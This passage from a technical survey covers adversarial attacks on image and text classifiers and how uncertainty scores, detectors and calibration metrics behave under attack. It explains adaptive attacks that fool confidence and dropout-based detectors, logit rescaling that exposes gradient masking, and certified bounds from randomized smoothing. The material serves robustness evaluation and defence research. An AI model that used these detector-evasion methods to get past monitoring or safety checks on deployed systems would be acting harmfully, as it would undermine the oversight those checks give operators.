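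Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network in each ensemble of ten, using FGSM or PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They kept only the images that this network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, then measured how well each score separated the attacked images from the originals.

| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the attacked network | Higher than on clean images | Lower than on clean images |
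| Entropy of the ensemble average | Higher, by a wider margin | Slightly higher |
| Best scores for detection | Total and aleatoric uncertainty of the ensemble | Epistemic uncertainty |

A two-class example with two networks suggests why the ranking reverses. Both networks give the true class a probability of 0.95 on a clean image. FGSM may lower both probabilities to about 0.5, so entropy is high but the networks agree. PGD may lower the attacked network's probability to 0.01 but the other's only to 0.9. The attacked network's entropy then falls from its clean-image value of 0.199 to 0.056, while mutual information rises from zero to 0.50.

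Under PGD, using high entropy in the attacked network to detect attacks worked worse than chance. When Schweighofer and colleagues reversed the rule and treated low entropy as suspicious, entropy became the best of all the scores. They note that this isn't a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack produces confident errors, and an attacker could add a constraint that keeps the entropy near its original value.

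Mutual information did well here partly because the attack directly targeted only one of the ten networks. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results from an attack on the ensemble average, since adversarial images often transfer between similar networks. That seems optimistic, because Feng and colleagues found no advantage for mutual information in Bayesian networks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

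An adaptive attacker includes the uncertainty score u in the objective:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · u(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. If u is predictive entropy or low confidence, avoiding detection hardly conflicts with causing an error, because attacks that maximise the loss already tend to produce confident errors.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapted an attack to a confidence threshold on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The detector's AUROC was 0.027, and it accepted 99.4% of the attacked images. Kalita and Singh had measured an AUROC of 0.023 at the same budget with plain PGD, which was not adapted to any detector. The networks and attack goals differed, but the similar AUROCs suggest that an attacker barely needs to adapt to beat a confidence threshold.

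More elaborate detectors have also done badly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness and three added a little. The other two helped noticeably only on simple data sets.

One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested measured how much a network's predictions varied over repeated passes with dropout, which is similar to mutual information. It caught 95% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid, and the detector still caught 60%. They attributed the attack's failure to its objective, which gradient descent handled poorly because the uncertainty score came from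 probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude.

In their second attempt, Carlini and Wagner sampled many fixed dropout patterns, each giving a slightly different network, and minimised the sum of the networks' Carlini–Wagner losses without computing the uncertainty. If every network predicts the same wrong class, there is little disagreement left to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, whereas the first attempt alone would have made the detector look moderately robust. Feng and colleagues' objection to averaging separate losses is weaker here, because each loss stops changing once its network predicts the target class by the chosen margin.

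The detector did force the attack to use larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their average L2 size rose about fivefold, to 1.1, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

One detector flags an image when its hidden-layer features are unlikely for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals. On MNIST, another detector worked only because natural digits have black borders and the attacks slightly brightened some border pixels.

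### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. A classifier that can reject inputs is robust at x, up to distance ε, if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects each point within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn such a classifier into one that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

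Suppose the new classifier receives a perturbed input x̂ within ε/2 of the clean input x. It first runs the original model and uses its answer if there is one. If the model rejects x̂, the new classifier searches for any point within ε/2 of x̂ that the model accepts, and returns the label of that point. Such a point always exists, because x itself is close enough and the model accepts it. Whichever accepted point the search finds, its distance from x is at most

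ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

by the triangle inequality. The model was robust up to ε, so the label is correct.

This construction is impractical because its search for an accepted point near x̂ can be an intractable optimisation problem for a deep network. But it needs no new training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a slow classifier with far better robustness would still be surprising.

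The argument also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a detector. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, the detector rejects x̂ whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If x̂ is within ε of x, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. Any x̂ that the detector accepts has the same label as the midpoint, so its label is also correct. This detector is slow as well, and it may reject clean inputs on which the original classifier wasn't robust.

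Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error)

One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke many of these detectors.

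The theorem still allows a detector to handle perturbations up to twice as large as the best robust classifiers can. The detector might also be fast even if the matching classifier is slow. If extra computation at test time turns out to improve robustness greatly, the 12 claims would look less suspicious. The theorem covers only worst-case perturbations of single inputs, measured by a proper distance metric, so it doesn't limit detectors of weak or fixed attacks, or tests that examine many inputs together.

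### A detector trained against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to recover the true class from images that make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and also lower the verifier's own probability for the true class. In use, the system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class that the classifier predicted.

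The table gives averages over three training runs. The attack budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 3.0 for L2. Each attack targeted the detector in its row. The last column uses a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

| Data | Detector | Attack | AUROC | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence threshold | L∞ | 0.027 | 0.5% |
| | Verifier | L∞ | 0.791 | 38.8% |
| | Verifier | L2 | 0.645 | 2.7% |
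| House numbers (SVHN) | Confidence threshold | L∞ | 0.091 | 2.3% |
| | Verifier | L∞ | 0.808 | 41.7% |
| | Verifier | L2 | 0.715 | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | Confidence threshold | L∞ | 0.016 | 0.0% |
| | Verifier | L∞ | 0.799 | 46.9% |
| | Verifier | L2 | 0.879 | 62.0% |

The verifier improves on the confidence threshold but still misses more than half of the L∞ attacks. Nearly all of the gain comes from training on attacks against the verifier itself. On CIFAR-10, leaving these attacks out of training reduced the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010.

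The size of the L2 budget may explain why the verifier failed against the L2 attack on two data sets but not on the third, STL-10. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 allows larger perturbations than the verifier saw in training. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and if the experiment kept that size, the L∞ attack could reach an L2 distance of 5.2.

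These results pass Tramèr's check. The classifier's clean error was about 7%, the false-alarm rate was 5.6%, and 57.2% of L∞ attacks were accepted, so the bound on robust accuracy with rejection is about 30%. That implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr lists for existing classifiers. The verifier's true robust accuracy may be lower than these tests suggest, because the attacks had to reach a preselected wrong class. An attacker who could choose the easiest wrong class would probably evade the verifier more often.

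Other recent detectors use information beyond the output probabilities. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a detector that compares hidden-layer outputs performs reasonably well under a tailored attack.

### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that catches most attacks can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean, so the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

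90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

Someone who investigates every alarm would check about 56 inputs for each attack found. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% without missing more attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ attack, the verifier catches 38.8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, so only 0.8% of its alarms would be real.

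AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it doesn't reflect this problem. An alarm can still be useful if it triggers only a small extra step, such as running a slower model or asking the user for a second photograph.

### Where the scores still help

Uncertainty scores can catch attackers who don't know about them or don't try hard. For example, if a model's confidence is usually high, a confidence threshold would flag images from a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 but miss those made with a larger κ.

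NLL and ECE become useful once the true labels are known, as when a lender learns which customers repaid. If a model's probabilities are correct, the expected NLL on each input equals the predictive entropy. A monitor can therefore subtract the average entropy from the average NLL and check whether the difference stays near its usual value.

In the hospital example, the attack raises this difference from −0.13 to 0.49. However, if the attacker sets the confidence on every scan to 0.8, the difference and the ECE are both zero, so the monitor should also track NLL itself. The 2/n bound implies that monitoring ECE works only if the attack affects a sizeable share of the inputs.

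Testing inputs in batches doesn't require labels. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones by measuring how widely the classifier's internal features spread and how they respond to small random noise. It sets the alarm threshold by shuffling the two sets together many times and recomputing the difference. This keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level as long as the distribution of clean inputs doesn't change.

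An earlier test, which compares the average features of the two sets, detected 91% of windows with 100 attacked images but only 59% of windows with 20. Zhou and colleagues report that their method detects almost every window of just 10 attacked images at a budget of 4/255. They also say it withstands an adaptive attack, but that claim needs independent testing, given what happened to earlier detectors. A change of camera or customers might also trigger the alarm, since the test detects any change in the features it measures.

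Batch tests suit attacks that come in bursts. Zhou and colleagues tested windows of 10 to 80 inputs in which at least 20% were adversarial. If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and these inputs arrive at random, only 7.7% of 80-input windows contain any, and a window with one is only 1.25% adversarial.

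## When is a score measured under attack misleading?

A score measured under attack describes only the inputs the attack found. If the attack fails, the probabilities stay close to their clean values, and a fragile network gets the same low NLL as a robust one. Even when the attack succeeds, the score depends on what the attack maximised, how the evaluation grouped the predictions and how large the logits were.

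### Attacks with no gradient to follow

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses the term gradient masking for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for instance because it is tiny or noisy, or points the wrong way. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them. Defenders can mask gradients without knowing it.

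Very large logits are one cause of misleading scores, because they can reduce the gradient that an attack follows to zero. Suppose that the true class in a two-class network has a logit lead of 4 on a clean input, and that the worst perturbation within the budget would turn this into a deficit of 2, where the NLL is 2.13. Multiplying all the logits by 50 raises the clean lead to 200 and the worst NLL within the budget to 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its lead exceeds about 17, and the other class's probability rounds to zero at about 104. At a lead of 200, the gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started and the measured NLL is zero.

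Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network. With its original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the same attack far more effective. AutoAttack's ratio loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, avoids the problem:

−(z_y − max_(k≠y) z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the average robust accuracy under one standard version of PGD was 54.84% when the attack used the cross-entropy and 50.47% when it used the ratio.

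*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested two-class classifiers for voting ballots, which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Two of the architectures had zero gradients, which made them look more robust than they were. The standard difference of logits ratio loss could not be used to attack them because it requires a third logit, but a modified version overcame the problem.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step so that the largest exceeds the next by a fixed amount t. They choose t to maximize the useful part of the gradient relative to the rounding error. With two classes, that part is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at 0.278 when t = 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which gives 0.269, close to the maximum.

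Rescaling the logits doesn't always help. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence whose largest logit was near 0 and whose other logits were near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant had broken an earlier defence with similar logits but did not work on this one, and the paper's hypothesis was that the attack needed a loss designed for the defence. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that reweighting the cross-entropy during adversarial training had masked the gradients in a way that was hard to notice unless the attack rescaled the logits.

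*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) deliberately masks the scores by multiplying the logits by a new random positive number at every query, which misleads attackers who rely on the returned probabilities. Each input keeps its predicted class, so every adversarial example still works. An attacker who sees at least three probabilities could remove the random factor, because it cancels in ln(p_1/p_2) / ln(p_1/p_3).

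### A text classifier that only looked robust

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much apparent robustness a change of temperature can create. They trained DeBERTa, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then divided its logits by a temperature far below 1. This sharpened model gives every text the same label as the original, but its mean confidence on clean reviews rises from 97.08% to 99.98%. A flattened model, with logits divided by a very large temperature, has a mean confidence of 50.00007%.

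The table gives accuracy in per cent. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training.

| Model and attacker | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Sharpened | 88.96 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Sharpened, attacker fits temperature | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
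| Flattened | 88.96 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Flattened, attacker fits temperature | 88.96 | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Flattened, attacker searches for temperature | 88.96 | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 39.18 | 56.54 | 61.07 | 66.73 |
| DDi-AT, attacker fits temperature | 87.90 | 31.80 | 18.36 | 23.08 | 22.89 |

Sharpening appears to triple the model's accuracy under TextFooler, although it doesn't change the model's prediction on any text. The attack ranks the words of a review by how much each affects the model's output, then replaces the most influential first. If confidence stays at almost exactly 1 whichever word the attack tests, the ranking is nearly arbitrary. Raina and colleagues found that the word rankings for the original and sharpened models had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means identical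 orders. The rankings probably differ because of rounding, since with two classes, exact arithmetic would order the words by their effect on confidence in the same way at every temperature.

The attacker can easily correct for this by choosing the temperature that minimises NLL on clean, labelled validation texts, attacking the rescaled model, and testing the resulting texts on the unmodified model. Rescaling preserves the order of the logits, so both models misclassify the same texts. Accuracy under TextFooler falls back to the original 17.82%, and the other attacks also regain nearly all of their effectiveness.

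Fitting the temperature by minimising NLL failed on the flattened model, whose confidence stayed at about 50%. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent works poorly because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. Searching for the temperature that minimised accuracy under attack on the validation set worked, but it required running the attack many times.

A developer can produce the same illusion by accident, as happened with DDi-AT. The method rescales the training gradient to a fixed length at every step, and this alone made the model extremely confident. Adding the same rescaling to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%, but accuracy fell to 18.79% once the attacker fitted a temperature.

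The sharpened model's NLL on clean reviews would have been a warning. The model is wrong on 11% of those reviews, and its average confidence is so high that it leaves very little probability for the true class when it is wrong. Its clean NLL must therefore be at least about 0.7, compared with 0.693 for always guessing 0.5.

The illusory gain in robustness varied between data sets. Sharpening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79% on news articles with four topics, but only from 5.77% to 16.62% on tweets labelled with six emotions. Raina and colleagues tested three encoder models and no large generative ones.

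They also found a smaller gain that remained after the correction. Dividing the logits by 200 during training, along with the gradient rescaling, raised the corrected accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% on the film reviews and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. A high training temperature pushes the logits further apart, so the gain would have looked bigger without the correction. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) claims "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. Large logits can disable these attacks, so the claim needs to be tested with rescaled logits or a scale-free loss.

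### Direct and transferred attacks

A direct attack estimates how much damage someone can do by optimising against the tested model. Scores under a transferred attack, which uses inputs made for a different model, are relevant if attackers can't query the system, but they give little information about the worst case.

Comparing a direct attack with a transferred one can expose a failed search. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on adversarial texts made for the original model. With DeepWordBug, the transferred texts cut accuracy to 48.53%, whereas the direct attack cut it only to 66.73%. As with Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid network, the direct attack had missed more damaging inputs. Transferred texts also lowered accuracy more than direct attacks did for TextFooler and PWWS, but not for BAE. Even so, transfer revealed less than half of the damage that the direct DeepWordBug attack had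 missed, since the same attack with a fitted temperature cut accuracy to 22.89%.

Another warning sign is accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget, since a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that accuracy rose and fell as the budget increased for one of its architectures.

### A separate attack for each score

A successful attack gives a worst-case estimate only for the score that it maximised. For example, a two-class model might be right on half of its inputs. Without changing any predicted label, an attacker can set the model's confidence anywhere from 0.62 to 0.78 on right answers and from 0.52 to 0.68 on wrong answers. ECE uses bins of width 0.1.

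| Attacker's aim | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | NLL | Top-label Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest NLL or Brier score | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Highest ECE | just over 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The first attacker lowers confidence in right answers and raises confidence in wrong ones as far as possible. Both groups land in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the underconfidence of the right answers largely cancels the overconfidence of the wrong ones. The second attacker moves the right answers just above 0.7, into the next bin. This makes them less underconfident, but ECE more than triples because the two groups' errors no longer cancel.

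Emde and colleagues make the same point about the Brier score and ECE. In their experiments, searching directly for the highest ECE always produced a higher ECE than using the confidences that maximise the Brier score, although the difference nearly disappeared at large budgets. The most damaging objective also differed between the standard and the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, as it had on ImageNet.

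The attack's objective can reverse a comparison between defences. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model resisted standard attacks, but when the attack targeted predictive entropy, it had lower accuracy and higher NLL than an undefended model at every perturbation strength. Ledda and colleagues had concluded that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, so this result is a reason to test each model with an entropy attack.

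A single PGD run can't give worst-case values for NLL, the Brier score and ECE at once. Even its NLL is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

### Calibration error on a finite test set

Opposite errors can cancel within a bin even without an attacker arranging it. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.81 and 90 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.89 and 80 of them are right. The classifier is underconfident by 0.09 on the first group and overconfident by 0.09 on the second. If a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds both groups, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. Bins of width 0.05 separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.09.

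Equal-count bins, as in AdaECE, would also separate these two groups if there were two bins. They help when an attack pushes nearly all confidences above 0.9, because nearly all predictions would then fall into just one of ten equal-width bins. But an equal-count bin can become very wide where predictions are sparse, so predictions with confidences of 0.4 and 0.8 can share a bin and their calibration errors can cancel. The bin edges also move when the attack changes the confidences, so the clean and attacked scores are computed with different bins.

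Small test sets push ECE upwards, and more so under attack. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near p and M equal-count bins, chance alone gives an ECE of roughly

0.8 · √(p(1 − p) · M/n)

With 1,000 inputs and 15 bins, the measured calibration error of a perfectly calibrated classifier is about 0.02 at 95% accuracy and 0.05 at 50%. An attack that lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% but leaves calibration perfect would therefore more than double the measured error.

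Calculation mistakes are also easy to make. Raina and colleagues report an ECE of 48.82% for their original model, which fits neither the clean reviews nor the texts altered by PWWS. On the clean reviews, the model's accuracy and mean confidence limit ECE to about 14%, and on the altered texts it would have to be at least 65%. Their standard code also failed on the flattened model, whose confidences were all close to 50%, so they computed its calibration error by hand as the accuracy minus 50%, or 38.96%.

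Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, ask what a finite data set can guarantee about the true calibration error of a two-class model,

CE = E|s − η(s)|

where s is the model's score for the positive class and η(s) is how often that class occurs at that score. (For top-label calibration, "the prediction is right" can serve as the positive class.) Without assumptions about η, no data set is large enough, and even continuity isn't a sufficient assumption. If η can jump about between neighbouring scores, the sampled scores reveal nothing about those in between.

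The first solution assumes a limit on the total amount by which η rises and falls. If η always rises with the score, this total is at most 1. An attack can break that pattern by making the most confident answers the least accurate. The total is still at most 1 if η only falls, but it can exceed 1 if η falls and then rises again.

The second solution avoids this assumption by adding a little random noise to each score, which smooths η. With noise on a scale of 1/64, η can't be steeper than 32, and the models separated the classes almost as well as before on three real data sets. The bounds are tighter, but getting within about 0.02 of the true error still took around ten million samples. The theoretical gap shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would leave a gap of about 0.2.

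Ordinary binned ECE was competitive with these methods on three of four artificial problems. On the fourth, its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data. The guarantees also assume independent samples. That assumption still holds when each input is attacked separately, but not when an attack coordinates its changes across the whole test set to raise ECE.

### Extreme inputs and the scale of the logits

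A program that computes the softmax first and the logarithm second will return an infinite NLL if a single true-class probability rounds to zero. Many evaluation scripts avoid this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but then the result depends on that minimum. Suppose that an attack creates a logit gap of 150 on 2% of inputs. With a minimum of 10^(−7), those inputs add 0.32 to the average NLL, and with 10^(−12) they add 0.55. The correct contribution is 3.0, which the program can get by working with the logits directly:

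−ln p_y = z_max − z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j − z_max)

The correct average then mostly reflects those 2% of inputs, so it helps to also report the median NLL or the share of the total NLL that comes from the worst 1% of inputs.

Two models can also differ in NLL only because their logits differ in scale. Suppose a two-class network is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8, which gives an NLL of 0.50. A second network with the same logits multiplied by three makes the same predictions with a confidence of 0.985, and its NLL is 0.85. After temperature scaling, both networks have an NLL of 0.50.

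*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature, and calls the result the calibrated log-likelihood. This score still depends strongly on accuracy. The argument concerns ordinary test data, where the choice of data for fitting the temperature is clear. Under attack, fitting the temperature on clean data gives the score of a system that someone could deploy. Fitting it on the attacked test set instead shows how much of the NLL could have been removed by rescaling the logits, but nobody could have known that temperature in advance.

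The temperature used to find the perturbations can differ from the one used to score them. An evaluator can search at whatever temperature makes the attack strongest, then score the resulting inputs at the deployed model's temperature.

### What to report

An evaluation of a ten-class image classifier could give these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack | PGD, 100 steps, 5 random restarts, no early stopping, run directly on the tested network |
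| Objective | Cross-entropy for the worst NLL, with separate runs for ECE and the Brier score |
| Budget | L∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Recalibration | Temperature fitted on 5,000 clean validation images, attack rerun afterwards |
| Check for masking | Attack repeated with rescaled logits and with a scale-free loss, strongest result kept |
| Calibration estimate | ECE with 15 equal-width bins and with 15 equal-count bins, 10,000 images, range over resampled test sets |
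| NLL calculation | From the logits, with no minimum probability; mean and median |
| Scores | Accuracy, NLL, full Brier score and ECE on the same images before and after the attack |
| Uniform guess | Accuracy 10%, NLL 2.30, full Brier score 0.90, ECE 0 (balanced classes) |

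## Can the worst-case calibration error be guaranteed?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case calibration error. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it holds for every perturbation within the budget, including untried ones. Researchers first developed certificates for predicted labels. Emde and colleagues extended them to calibration after showing that attacks on a classifier's confidence can ruin its calibration without changing its accuracy. Their bound on the Brier score is guaranteed, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Their figure for ECE is only an approximation, although the Brier score bound implies a looser guaranteed one.

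### Randomised smoothing

Large networks are hard to certify directly, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies a different classifier built from the original network. This smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on all of them, and returns the class with the most votes. If an attacker shifts x slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still mostly overlaps the original distribution, so the vote can't change much.

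Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes. In the worst case, the network's votes for that class all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ. Even then, the class's share after the attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm. The class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means

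‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the label. The proof requires no assumptions about the network. *Position* (2025) describes this worst-case argument as the best-performing of several ways to derive a certificate from smoothing.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They use a lower confidence bound, so the stated radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% ordinary accuracy and was certifiably right on 49% of images. For a radius of 3.0,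 the figures were 44% and 12%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a low-compute substitute for compute-intensive certificates, tuned to keep its rate of false approvals below a chosen level. This guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for any particular input or class.

The share of votes isn't a confidence. A noisy copy counts the same whether the network gives the winning class 51% or 99%, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead. If the average for some class is p̄, then after any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most R it lies between

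Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + R/σ)

For p̄ = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, these limits are 0.78 and 0.96.

Kumar and colleagues get tighter limits by using the spread of the probabilities as well as their average. Suppose half of the noisy copies give a class a probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 1.0, so the average is 0.8. If R is half of σ, the simple lower limit is 0.63. But the probability never falls below 0.6, so the attacker can only reduce the part of the average above 0.6, and the lower limit rises to 0.6 + 0.4 · Φ(−0.5), or 0.72.

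Emde and colleagues take the label from the vote and the confidence from the largest average probability, and these can belong to different classes. If 60% of the copies give class A a probability of 0.51 and class B 0.49, and the other 40% give B 0.99, then A wins the vote but B has the higher average, 0.69. The limits still hold, but 0.69 isn't the confidence in the predicted label.

### The certified Brier score

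The bound on the Brier score needs two certificates for each prediction. One guarantees that the label doesn't change within radius R, and the other that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. An attacker then can't affect which predictions are right and can only move their confidence. The squared error of a right prediction is largest at the lower limit, and that of a wrong prediction is largest at the upper limit. With c equal to 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the worst top-label Brier score is

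certified Brier score = (1/n) Σ [ c(1 − l)² + (1 − c)u² ]

Here is the calculation for three predictions:

| Prediction | Certified range of confidence | Worst confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The average is 1.09/3, or 0.363. No other confidences within these ranges give a higher score. A real attack may be unable to reach the ends of the ranges, so the true worst case may be lower.

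Sampling error has little effect on the score. With 2,000 inputs, two certificates per input and a 0.1% chance of failure per certificate, we should expect at most four failures, each of which can add at most 1/2,000.

A more important limitation is that Emde and colleagues count only predictions whose label certificate reaches radius R. If 60% of predictions qualify and their certified Brier score is 0.36, the bound for the whole test set is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.62, because the squared error of the other predictions can't exceed 1. Two models' scores at the same radius may also be based on different images, because the images that qualify depend on the model.

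The amount of noise also affects the score. Models smoothed with little noise had better certified Brier scores at small radii, but their scores roughly doubled by a radius of 0.25. With more noise, the increase was less than half.

### A bound on negative log-likelihood

The limits on average probabilities hold for every class, including the true one. Let p_low be a lower confidence bound on the average probability of the true class for the clean input. Then

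attacked NLL ≤ −(1/n) Σ ln Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − R/σ)

Kumar and colleagues state their theorem for probabilities, not NLL, so this bound is derived from their result. In the example above, the true class has a probability of at least 0.70 in one correct prediction and 0.40 in the other. The wrong prediction needs a separate lower limit on the true class's probability, because we don't know how the probability outside the predicted class is divided. If that limit is 0.10, the NLL can't exceed (0.357 + 0.916 + 2.303)/3, or about 1.19.

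This bound doesn't need a label certificate, so it can cover the whole test set, but it can fail when the model is confidently wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, and with 100,000 noisy copies the margin is about 0.006. If the true class's average probability is smaller than that, its lower limit is zero and the bound on NLL is infinite. Mixing 1% of a uniform forecast into a ten-class model's output would solve this by capping each input's NLL at 6.9.

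An earlier method bounds the loss without random sampling. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, study networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They enclose all the logits that an attacker could produce in a larger convex set, which is easier to search. From this set they compute a lower limit, m_k, on the true class's logit lead over each other class k. It follows that

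−ln p_y ≤ ln(1 + Σ_(k≠y) exp(−m_k))

If the true class's logit is guaranteed to exceed those of the other two classes by at least 2 and 1, the NLL can't exceed 0.41. Wong and Kolter train networks to minimise a worst-case loss of this kind. On MNIST, one of their networks had a guaranteed error rate below 5.8% for L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that randomised smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet.

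### Why calibration error is harder to bound

Because opposite errors within a bin cancel in ECE, the worst confidence for one prediction depends on which others share its bin. An attacker can also move predictions between bins. Consider the same three predictions with two bins, one below 0.5 and one from 0.5 upwards. The first prediction always stays in the upper bin, which leaves four arrangements:

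| Bin of second prediction | Bin of third prediction | Worst confidences | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Upper | 0.95, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Upper | Lower | 0.70, 0.50, just under 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Upper | Upper | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Lower | Lower | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20 |

The confidences that maximise the Brier score (0.70, 0.40 and 0.80) give an ECE of only 0.37, because the first prediction's underconfidence cancels part of the third's overconfidence.

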